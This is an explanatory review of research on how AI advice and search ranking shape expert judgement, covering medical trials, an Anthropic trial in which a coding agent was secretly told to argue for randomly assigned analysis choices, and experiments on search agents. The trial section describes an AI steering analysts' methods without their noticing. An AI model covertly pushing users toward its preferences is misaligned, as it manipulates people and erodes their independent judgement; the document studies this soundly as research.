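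Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In an earlier trial led by Goh, which Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test either explanation. In a separate trial on treatment decisions, a language model improved doctors' performance, but doctors with the model did no better than the model alone.

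### Do real experts on real tasks show the effect?

Some researchers suspect that experiments exaggerate automation bias because participants have little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined studies of AI systems, many of which explained their recommendations to users. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not.

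Five of the studies that found automation bias had recruited workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. These workers had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and they earned more by finishing quickly. Two others used people with relevant knowledge, such as medical students, but gave them unfamiliar work such as labelling articles by topic. Three studies in which experts did tasks that matched their jobs found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts suitable tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche infer that a large part of the reported effect could come from participants with no incentive to review the advice properly.

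This is a good reason not to use crowd workers' error rates as estimates for professionals, but it is weaker evidence that professionals are safe from automation bias. The survey covers few studies, and its groups of studies with automation bias add up to ten instead of nine. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present, so difficulty may explain some of the difference. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were experts rating the kind of image they might see at work, although no patient depended on their answers.

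*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of doctors treating real patients, with 2,069 participants and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A chatbot interviewed some patients before their appointments and wrote the specialist a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when specialists received these reports and 4.4 minutes in the group without the chatbot.

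Tao and colleagues tested whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions by training software to distinguish the doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from those on other patients. They used 876 sets of notes, and the software did no better than chance (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.57, p = 0.81). The notes on the two groups also did not differ significantly in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. Tao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

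The result suggests that doctors were not copying the reports wholesale. But the researchers had deliberately made copying difficult by showing the reports on patients' phones, and doctors read them for only 15 seconds on average. The trial also had no planted errors, so it did not test what doctors do when the advice is wrong. Suppose the chatbot was wrong about one patient in 25 and doctors followed the wrong advice half the time. Only 2% of the notes would contain an error from the chatbot, and software checking for a general difference between the groups would probably miss these errors.

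Doctors' notes also agreed with the chatbot in most cases. For diagnosis, they agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In the rest, the doctors had left that part of the notes blank. The agreement may be because the chatbot was usually right or because the doctors followed it, and the comparison cannot show which. The doctors did notice the advice, since 63 of the 111 specialists named the chatbot's preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

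### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

People with more experience in the task showed less automation bias in all three image-reading experiments that measured experience. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists' reliance on AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience. Knowledge of AI seems less protective. After Kahn and colleagues accounted for whether someone was a cadet, neither AI background nor trust in AI significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Skill in the practice rounds did not predict it either, so it remains unclear why cadets followed wrong advice less.

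Difficulty matters partly because it affects how easily a person can check the advice. A radiologist can look again at a spot the software has marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take almost as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this difference could explain why AI has helped more with detecting abnormalities than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested this directly. If the explanation is right, an analyst would be safer with a tool that points to a paragraph than with one that offers an overall assessment.

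The evidence on workload is mixed. The pathologists relied somewhat more on AI when they had ten seconds, but Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which time pressure reduced reliance. A countdown also poorly simulates a long shift with a backlog of cases, when people may be tired as well as hurried.

Higher stakes ought to make people check advice more carefully, and the survey by Ziadeh and Knoche is consistent with that. But researchers have barely tested this with experts, because they cannot ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care. Experiments with known errors tend to have low stakes, and in trials with real patients, researchers rarely learn which individual pieces of advice were wrong.

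Whether the adviser is a machine may matter less than the term "automation bias" implies. Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In the aircraft experiment, too, cadets and young members of the public switched their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI. An organisation that replaces a junior colleague's summary with a chatbot's may therefore swap one source of undue influence for another, though the chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who uses it.

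### From planted errors to everyday work

Researchers plant errors in the advice so that they know when it is wrong, and because waiting for a good tool to fail would take too long. The resulting error rates are often unrealistically high. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set and for half the cases in the trial of AI-trained doctors.

An experiment in which many of the AI's suggestions are wrong exaggerates the overall loss of accuracy. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions implies that they rated about 62% of the 40 images correctly. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and they had behaved the same way, they would have rated about 77% correctly.

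However, they might have behaved differently, since people tend to check a reliable tool less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An artificial error rate could therefore overstate a tool's overall harm and understate how likely an expert is to accept each mistake.

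The best evidence on whether AI support does more good than harm in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 participants, which Sánchez also reviews. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76), so AI support increased detection without increasing missed cancers overall. Automation bias may still have caused some individual misses, but these could not be identified from the trial because it compared two groups of women rather than two readings of the same woman's images.

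Screening programmes can make this comparison because many missed cancers later cause symptoms. When an intelligence analyst or lawyer never sees a report, nothing may later reveal that they missed it, so an organisation could use a filtering tool for years without learning whether its experts were missing more than before.

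## Can experts tell how far an AI has shaped their judgement?

The little evidence there is suggests that experts often can't tell. In an experiment published in October 2026, analysts who considered their final recommendation mainly their own had followed the AI about as much as those who credited the AI with the leading role. They were choosing between defensible options that the evidence did not settle. Researchers cannot measure influence on such judgement calls by counting errors, as they do with mammogram readings.

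### Measuring influence without a right answer

Suppose an analyst has to decide whether to measure farms' productivity by harvest per hectare or harvest per dollar spent. An AI recommends harvest per hectare, and she uses it. She may have followed the AI or preferred that measure all along. If 80% of analysts prefer it and the AI always recommends it, their choices will match its recommendation 80% of the time even if nobody reads it.

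An expert who records her opinion before seeing an AI's advice can only partly tell how far the advice changed it, because opinions also change without advice. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) challenges the common assumption that scientists' assessments of research ideas stay fixed. Many analysts also have no opinion to record until they are well into the work.

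The researchers solve this by flipping a coin for each analyst and secretly instructing the AI to favour one option or the other. If 80% of analysts already prefer harvest per hectare and the AI has no influence, 80% of those whose AI favours that measure will agree with it, as will 20% of those whose AI favours the other. The average is 50%, however popular either option is, so agreement well above 50% must come from the AI's influence.

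The effect itself is the gap between the two groups. If a is the share of analysts who choose option A when the AI favours A, and b is the share who choose A when the AI favours B, then for groups of equal size:

agreement = 50% + (a − b) / 2

Agreement of 75% would therefore mean a gap of 50 percentage points. The method measures only the average influence, so it cannot identify which analysts would have chosen differently without the AI.

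### The trial of analysts and the farm programme

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, used this method in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, their participants were 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out whether one thing causes another. Fifty worked with the coding agent Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

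The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or discontinue a paid advisory programme for its members. To reach a recommendation, they made four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) reproduces the researchers' diagram of the options, and OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями* gives the agreement rate for each decision. The last column of the table is calculated with the formula above, assuming groups of equal size.

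| Decision | Options | Agreement with the agent | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Harvest per hectare, or harvest per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or farms in proportion to production | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels of productivity, or changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% | 64 points |
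| Farms covered | All members, or only farms enrolled in the programme | 81% | 62 points |

Such choices can decide the result. In a hypothetical cooperative, nine small farms each produce 10 tonnes and one large farm produces 210. The programme raises output by 6% on the small farms and has no effect on the large one. The average gain is 5.4% if every farm counts equally, but only 1.8% if farms count in proportion to production. The cooperative in the trial had set a threshold of 3–4% for a worthwhile gain, so the weighting alone would determine whether the programme passed here.

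A coin flip set the agent's preference separately for each analyst and each decision, including the final recommendation. The researchers told the agent to argue for the assigned option without misrepresenting the data, and to give up its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts did not know about these instructions.

Across the four decisions about method, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, a gap of about 72 points. Chance cannot plausibly explain a result this far from 50%. Even if each analyst's four decisions were counted as a single observation, a rough 95% interval would run from 76% to 96%.

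Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for either option. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent then favoured the other option, but in only 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% figure shows that these analysts seldom abandoned a preference on their own, although the agent's support may also have made them surer of it.

A switching rate of 60% is far higher than the rates at which people followed wrong AI advice in the aircraft experiment with West Point cadets, but in that experiment the picture on the screen contradicted the bad advice. In the farm task, there was a sound argument for either option, so an analyst who checked the agent's reasoning would have found nothing wrong with it.

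### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent's preference had less effect on analysts' final recommendations than on their decisions about method. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. This 18-point gap is a quarter of the average gap for decisions about method. With only 50 analysts, a rough 95% interval for the gap is −9 to 45 points.

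TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports the researchers' own tests, which covered the full range of recommendations, including a third option of prolonging the programme. The simple comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the main analysis, which adjusted for participants' characteristics, was not (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the direction the researchers expected. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both values, putting them above the conventional 0.05 threshold. One-tailed tests are defensible here because the researchers had good reason to expect the agent to pull analysts towards its own side, but the direct effect on the recommendation remains uncertain.

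The researchers think this is because analysts already had their numerical results by this stage and could compare them with the cooperative's threshold. The agent's earlier arguments could still have affected those results. For example, an analyst whose agent had persuaded her to weight farms by production might reach a lower estimate and, given that estimate, correctly recommend against expansion.

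Consistent with this explanation, Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that the researchers built a statistical model that correctly predicted 82% of the final outcomes. Anthropic's blog post attributes this to the coin flips alone. About 45% of analysts recommended expansion, so always predicting that an analyst would not recommend it would be right about 55% of the time. The 82% may overstate the model's accuracy, however. A model with several inputs can fit 50 people well partly by chance, and if the researchers tested it on the same people they had used to build it, it would do worse on new analysts.

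### Was it a mistake to follow the agent?

TecnoAndroid points out that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. Every option in the trial was defensible, so the 86% is not an error rate. An analyst who had no view on weighting and accepted a good case for counting farms equally did nothing unreasonable. She might also have assumed that the agent favoured this option because it had compared it with the alternative, when a coin toss had decided the choice.

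The objection is right about individual analysts, but the problem remains for anyone who relies on their work. The cooperative wanted to know what an experienced analyst would conclude from its data, but the method it got depended heavily on a coin toss. The researchers suggest that experts often form a position during the analysis rather than before it. If an agent argues persuasively for only one option at that point, the expert may adopt its assumptions without giving the alternative enough attention. This is a plausible explanation for the 86%, though the trial did not measure how much thought each analyst gave to the option she rejected.

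Turner, who is independent of Anthropic, similarly concludes that an analysis can look sound, with correct code and calculations, yet depend on judgement calls its author barely considered. He argues that an analyst who puts her name to a result should be able to explain why those choices suit the question.

The researchers deliberately gave the trial's agent strong preferences so that they could measure the effect on analysts, and they acknowledge that this effect may be weaker in everyday work. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate of how often analysts adopt an ordinary agent's choices. However, an ordinary agent could still influence analysts without arguing for a method. If it picks one while writing code and never mentions the alternative, an analyst who doesn't read the code closely may not realise there was a choice.

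The trial also covered only one task, a limit that Anthropic itself states, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*. Wright adds that the participants knew causal inference but not farming, and that real board members might have been less willing to go along with the agent. This criticism applies less to the choice between levels and changes over time, which is a statistical question in the participants' own field. But whether large farms should count for more depends on what the cooperative is for, and a member would probably have had a firm view about that.

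The trial's comparison with analysts who worked alone is much weaker than its randomised comparison between AI agents with different preferences. Analysts with the agent took a median of 65 minutes, and those without it took 90. Three of the 50 with the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 without it. But the 11 had chosen to work without the agent and had less experience on average, which may explain some or all of the difference. The trial also cannot show that an AI influences analysts more than a persuasive colleague would, because the randomised comparison was only between AI agents.

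Anthropic was testing its own product. It is somewhat reassuring that its researchers published a result that is awkward for the company, but their figures for speed and errors also favour the product. A team at another institution could repeat the method with any model that accepts hidden instructions. Alex Imas, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago who also directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, called the research one of the most important pieces of social science on human and AI interaction that he had seen in some time. He was judging the importance of the question and the result, so his praise is no substitute for a replication.

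### What the analysts knew about the influence

When the analysts explained their choices after the task, 77% of them gave at least one answer that used an argument the agent had made earlier, sometimes in almost the same words. Only 15% said that an argument had come from the agent. Wright concludes that the analysts were presenting the agent's analysis as their own, apparently without realising it.

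The two percentages do not establish that. An analyst explaining why she measured harvest per hectare may give the standard reason, which the agent would also have given. Near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain as coincidence. But an analyst could know where an argument came from and not mention it because she had been asked about her reasons, not her sources, or because everyone involved knew she was using Claude Code. TecnoAndroid notes that it is unclear whether the analysts knowingly left out the agent.

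The answers about ownership are better evidence of whether analysts noticed the agent's influence. In the final survey, 52% of respondents rated the recommendation as more their own judgement than the agent's. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who acknowledged its leading role. If people could sense the influence accurately, those who claimed ownership should have followed the agent less.

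Even this result has a weakness, because the survey asked about the final recommendation, on which the agent's direct effect was small, while its clearest influence was on the choice of methods. An analyst who compared her estimate with the threshold and decided for herself could reasonably call the recommendation her own, even if the agent had persuaded her to use the methods behind the estimate. She might be thinking only of that last step and overlooking the four before it.

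Analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, so asking analysts how sure they were would not have helped a manager identify the most influenced reports either. Only six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on human decisions, and none of them suspected that the agent's preferences were random.

People failed to recognise outside influences on their judgement long before AI assistants existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave property listings with manipulated prices to undergraduates and to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The listed price influenced the estate agents' judgement as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional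 judgement. Experience may therefore help people explain a decision better without helping them know what caused it. The analysts in the farm trial could explain their decisions even more easily, because the AI agent had given them professional reasons along with its preference.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

AI advice can also change whether people think they know enough to answer at all. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They released the work in July 2026, and it had not yet passed peer review when IBM interviewed Capraro about it. Participants could answer or decline to answer six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The questions required no professional skill, so the results are about people in general and only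 suggestive about experts.

The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people gave correct answers 27.5% of the time when working alone and 9.2% when they had access to AI.

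The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about AI in ordinary use, since the researchers selected questions on which the advice would be bad. More importantly, people became surer as they became less accurate. Capraro told IBM that confidence rose by a factor of 2.5, while TecnoAndroid reports that it nearly doubled. This matters because people who have accepted a wrong answer have no reason to look up the right one, as they could if they admitted they didn't know.

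Some of this behaviour could be sensible, because when wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess is always at least as good as declining. The researchers addressed this in three experiments by paying for correct answers, penalising wrong ones and giving nothing for declining. Participants then sought or followed the AI's advice less often and answered more accurately, and in two of the three experiments they declined significantly more questions. They still declined far less often than people without AI. Even with penalties, participants who believed that the model was usually right had good reason to answer, and could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions it got wrong.

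Capraro considers the behaviour closer to outsourcing a judgement than to weighing a second opinion. He contrasts it with earlier research in which people moved only part of the way towards a human adviser's view. But the experiments compared AI advice with no advice, so they do not show that people would have resisted the same wrong answers from a person. The researchers suggest that an available answer lowers the confidence people need before they commit, although they did not test this. Participants still declined less often in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask.

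This matters for professional analysis because the correct finding is often that the evidence doesn't answer the question. An analyst whose tool always returns something that looks like an answer, as the AI search did in the Bundeswehr University experiment, might fill a gap that she would otherwise have reported. However, her work has much higher stakes than a film quiz, and the researchers caution that results could differ when decisions have serious consequences or when the advice is usually right.

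### Mistaking shared views for independent ones

An analyst who does not know which parts of her view came from an AI may count the same evidence twice. Suppose she and an AI each have a 70% chance of being right about a question with two possible answers, and they work independently. They will both be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they have a 49/58, or 84%, chance of being right. If she took her answer from the AI and later treats its agreement as confirmation, the chance is still 70%. She needs to remember where her answer came from to know which figure applies. In the farm trial, about half the surveyed analysts regarded the recommendation as mainly their own.

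The same mistake can occur between organisations. The Anthropic researchers warn that if many experts defer to the same few models, "apparent consensus may then reflect the model's priors rather than independent judgment". Their concern extends to research and public policy, where readers often take agreement between separate teams as a sign that a result is reliable.

The trial's figures give a sense of how large this effect could be. If ten teams without AI faced one of the four choices about method, and each was equally likely to pick either option, at least eight would agree about 11% of the time. A reader might therefore reasonably take such agreement as a sign that the option was better. If all ten teams used agents with the same preference and followed it 86% of the time, at least eight would agree about 85% of the time.

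Real models probably have weaker preferences than the agents in the trial, and experts seldom split exactly evenly, so the true effect would usually be smaller. But the trial assigned preferences by coin flip, so they would tend to cancel out across a group of analysts, whereas teams that use the same commercial model are likely to receive the same preference.

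## How does the order of search results change what people read and conclude?

The agent in the farm trial influenced analysts by arguing for one option. A ranked list contains no argument, but its order affects which documents people open and therefore what evidence they reason from. People open a document more often when it is higher on the list, even if it is no better than the ones below it. Researchers call this position bias, and experiments have repeatedly found it among students and members of the public. There is less evidence on experts, and most of it comes from medicine.

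### The examination model

A simple model treats the chance that someone opens a search result as the product of two other chances:

chance of opening = chance of looking at that rank × chance that the item attracts someone who looks

Suppose investigators want to know whether a carmaker kept selling a model after learning its brakes were faulty, and a search returns three documents. The numbers in the table are invented.

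| Rank | Document | Look at this rank | Attracted, if they look | Open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press release about the recall | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | News story about the recall | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | Engineer's warning, written before the sales | 20% | 80% | 16% |

The engineer's warning is the only document that answers the question, and most investigators who see it in the list open it. But 84% of all investigators never read it, nearly always because they stopped looking before the third result. If the software had ranked it first, 80% would have opened it.

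Under this model, clicks are a poor guide to quality because they depend partly on a result's position. A company that records only clicks would find the press release almost twice as popular as the warning. It could recover the warning's true appeal of 80% by dividing its 16% click rate by the 20% of people who looked at the third result, but only if it knew how many people looked. Software that learned from the raw clicks would leave the warning in third place, where it would continue to attract few clicks.

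Experiments that changed the order of results suggest that a document's attractiveness depends somewhat on where it appears, although the model in this form assumes that it doesn't.

### Experiments that reordered the results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell University students while they answered ten questions with Google, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The 29 students with usable recordings in the first phase looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. They looked much less at results below about the sixth, which they usually had to scroll to see. Before clicking the top result, they had looked at the second 57% of the time and at the fifth 9%.

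In the second phase, software altered Google's results before the students saw them. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped and five saw the whole page in reverse order. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything. Independent judges rated how relevant each result looked from its title and short extract.

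The table combines the normal and swapped groups. It counts the results pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Result that judges rated more relevant | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

When the two results were equally relevant, the first received 20 of 24 clicks, whereas clicks would have divided about evenly if order had no influence. The first result received 15 of 24 clicks even when the second was better. Joachims and colleagues concluded that students trusted Google to put the best result first. Trust may not fully explain the pattern, since many students who clicked the top result in the first phase had not yet looked at the second result. The counts also come from only 11 people, each of whom contributed many clicks.

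Students who saw the reversed page partly compensated by reading more of the extracts and clicking further down, at an average rank of 4.03 compared with 2.66 in the normal order. But the top-five results they clicked were, on average, less relevant than those the other students clicked. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) likewise found that students examined degraded results more carefully but had less success with them. The two papers share five authors and a design, so the second is not independent confirmation. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, moved the result people needed to different places on the first page. When it was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often.

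*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, a German replication by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, used the same three orders with 25 students in 2016 and found a weaker effect. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when it was listed first, about 55% when it was second and about 50% when it was last. Position influenced what the students looked at more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

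This is encouraging, but analysts may not do the same. Most of the students were studying library science or related subjects, and they rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task, so they may have given high ratings to pages they had already chosen. Half the tasks asked for a particular web page, such as a zoo's home page, which is easy to recognise in a list. An analyst looking for signs of sanctions evasion may not recognise the decisive document from a two-line extract, and doesn't know whether it exists. Compensating for a bad order also took time, with students spending an average of 38 seconds looking at a reversed page of results and 17 seconds at a normal one.

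One explanation for position bias is that people save effort by accepting the first result that seems good enough. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) suggests that people may also take a high rank as a sign that they can trust the source's expertise. People who are saving effort may read further when the stakes are high, but those who take rank as evidence of quality could read the whole page of results and still give the top ones too much weight.

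### From what people read to what they conclude

The order of search results can change an analyst's conclusion when the documents disagree and she reads only some of them. Suppose 30 documents bear on whether a company broke the law, half point each way, and she reads four. If she picks them at random, all four will favour the company about one time in 20. If the software happens to rank the favourable documents first and she reads the top four, all of them will favour the company. She could weigh everything she read perfectly and still reach a conclusion that the full set does not support.

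In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson tested this with elections. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, they recruited 102 people in San Diego for each of the first three experiments. Participants read short biographies of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election and said which they preferred. They then searched for more information and stated their preferences again. The researchers had ordered some participants' search results to favour one candidate.

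Epstein and Robertson called the influence of biased search results on undecided voters the search engine manipulation effect. Their research comprised five experiments with 4,556 participants in the United States and India. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, reports that biased results shifted undecided voters' preferences by between 20% and 80%, with the highest figures coming from particular demographic groups.

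These percentages measure growth in the favoured candidate's support relative to its starting level, so they are easy to misread. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports an experiment with 208 participants in which a biased ranking increased the number backing the favoured candidate by 44.1%. If 100 of them had backed that candidate at first, about 144 would have after searching, a gain of 21 percentage points. That is still large for a search that lasted about four minutes on average.

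In the same experiment, participants' impression of the favoured candidate barely moved, from 7.1 to 6.9, but their impression of the opponent fell from 7.1 to 4.4. This suggests that they were reacting to criticism of the opponent in the roughly four pages they each opened. When the researchers added an answer box above the results, participants opened about three pages instead of four. The shift in votes was 48.7%, not significantly more than without the box.

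In the largest of the 2015 experiments, with more than 2,000 participants from every US state, only 8.6% noticed the bias, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a 2024 replication by Epstein's group. Those who noticed shifted even further towards the favoured candidate than the others. This does not show that a warning would be useless, because the people who noticed were not a random selection. They may have read more of the biased pages, which could have made them both more likely to notice the slant and more strongly influenced by it.

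The effect has held up in later experiments, at least in those Epstein helped run. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) repeated the test as part of three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, and the repeat found a shift of 39.0%. The group has since reported similar effects on opinions about non-political topics. Replications by teams unconnected to Epstein would be more persuasive.

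The setting is a stronger reason for caution, because Americans choosing between Australian candidates know little about them, have no party loyalty at stake and hear nothing about them from friends or newspapers. The figures should not be read as predictions for a real election, where people learn about candidates from many sources over months. Google said that it makes no ranking adjustments specific to elections or candidates. Its reply concerns deliberate manipulation, but a ranking that favoured one side by accident could have the same effect.

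An analyst who has followed a country for ten years is quite unlike these participants, because she already knows much of the evidence and would probably notice if half of it were missing. But analysts also have to write about companies, people and places they hadn't heard of the day before. An analyst with one search tool and an afternoon to reach a view on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as an undecided voter.

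*The Multiple Platforms Effect* suggests that people learn to trust high-ranked results because most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is nearly always right. They then carry the habit over to questions that have no single correct answer. This explanation would apply to experts too. If it is correct, a better search engine could make the problem worse by rewarding the habit more consistently.

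### Clinicians who searched for answers

In *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) tested 75 Australian doctors and specialist nurses. The participants had an average of 17 years' clinical experience, according to *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, which describes the same group. Each answered eight questions, such as which device best delivers inhaled medicine to a child during a moderate asthma attack, then looked for evidence with an online search system and answered again. They had 80 minutes in all.

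The clinicians answered 29% of the questions correctly before searching and 50% afterwards. The groups of clinicians differed in accuracy before searching, but not significantly afterwards. Searching was clearly worthwhile overall, although it led to an error in a small proportion of cases and half the final answers were still wrong.

In an experiment by McKibbon and Fridsma, searching for information spoiled almost as many of the clinicians' answers as it corrected. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* reports that 23 clinicians answered 46 questions using whatever resources they preferred, spending about 13 minutes on each. They had 18 answers right before searching and 19 afterwards. According to *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, 11% of the answers went from right to wrong. That is five answers, so six must have gone from wrong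 to right.

*Net Improvement of Correct Answers* also describes research on 33 emergency-medicine residents who searched Google. After searching, they gave more correct answers and slightly more wrong ones, and they were much more confident. A doctor who finds something in a search may feel that she has checked her answer when she has only read the top results.

None of these experiments changed the order of the results, so they cannot show how many of the errors came from ranking rather than from other causes, such as a clinician misreading a good source or finding an outdated one. *Net Improvement of Correct Answers* comes somewhat closer, because it compared PubMed's main search screen with a version that filters for stronger types of study. Practising clinicians did no better with the filter. However, the researchers collected fewer searches than the roughly 1,000 they had planned, set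 no time limit, and recruited people who were probably skilled at searching, so they could easily have missed a benefit for hurried or less experienced clinicians.

Lawyers and systematic reviewers often use ranked lists with more discipline. If a review team agrees to read the first 2,400 abstracts, then under the examination model the chance of looking at an abstract is 100% down to the cut-off and zero below it. This removes most of the position bias among the abstracts they read, although tiredness or a belief that lower-ranked abstracts are probably irrelevant could still affect their decisions.

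### AI agents that search for the user

An AI search agent writes its own queries and chooses which results to open before it answers. Fatigue does not limit it, and it could in principle open every result. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) found in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* that two agents often did not open the decisive page, even when it was at the top of the first list of results.

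The agents ran on Nemotron and Qwen3.5, two fairly small language models that anyone can download. The researchers gave them 25 or 26 questions that required several linked facts, and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each search returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview, and the agents could search or open pages for up to 20 rounds. In half the runs, the conversation already contained a wrong answer that the same model had given without searching. In some runs the agents searched normally, while in others the researchers placed a page containing the correct answer at the top of the first list of results.

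| Agent and conversation | Answer page listed in normal search | Decisive source opened in normal search | Decisive source opened when answer page placed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, no earlier answer | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| Nemotron, wrong earlier answer | 31% | 8% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5, no earlier answer | 44% | 24% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5, wrong earlier answer | 44% | 32% | 36% |

Placing the answer page first guaranteed that it appeared in the results, whereas it appeared in well under half of the normal runs. But the top position seems to have had little effect beyond that. In normal searches, the agents opened a decisive source about half as often as the answer page appeared. With the page placed first, they opened one about 40% of the time. The comparison is rough, because an agent's own queries may have found pages with more promising previews.

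People often miss a low-ranked document because they never look at it. These agents received all five previews as text, so their failures probably had more to do with which previews looked relevant. A 500-character preview may not contain the answer. On a question with several steps, the page that answers the last step may look irrelevant to an agent still working on the first.

Longer lists did not solve the problem. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, Pagadala and colleagues gave the agents 20 results per search instead of five. The share of answer pages that appeared in the results rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5, with a 95% interval from −5 to 6. A company that judged its search tool only by whether the right page appeared in the results would have counted this as an improvement. Supplying the decisive passage at the start raised accuracy over normal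 search by 26 points for Nemotron and 57 for Qwen3.5, compared with 10 and 22 points for placing the answer page first.

Even with the passage, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs. A user would notice a missing answer, but a wrong one is harder to spot. In a separate set of runs, Qwen3.5 repeated the earlier wrong answer to ten questions. The page with the correct answer had appeared in its search results for eight of them, but the agent had opened it for only three. Someone reading the finished answer would have had no sign that the search had returned the correct page.

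These rates are unlikely to apply to the best commercial agents. The models were small, the researchers chose questions that each model had already answered wrongly, and no independent person checked the passages or the scoring. The experiment is better evidence that agents can fail this way than of how often they do. It also shows that an agent can search for the right information, receive it and still not use it, so a long search record doesn't prove that the answer is based on the best evidence found.

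### Pages written to be selected

Publishers also influence the order of results through search engine optimisation, the practice of designing a website so that it ranks highly for chosen search terms. *The SEO effect* distinguishes "white hat" techniques, which search engines accept, from "black hat" ones, for which they may remove a site. Schultheiß and colleagues note that organisations often hire specialists for this work. A high rank can therefore reflect the publisher's budget as well as the page's relevance. A company under investigation might fill the first page of results with accurate but flattering articles, and an analyst who read only those could form a one-sided view without reading anything false.

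Publishers can also influence which pages an agent opens. If the agent chooses from titles and short previews, a publisher can write both to resemble an answer to a likely question. Someone who sees only the agent's answer has less chance than someone who scans the results to notice that, for example, four of the five use the same phrases or come from related sites. Pagadala and colleagues used a fixed public collection, so their experiment did not test how the agents would respond to pages written to attract them.

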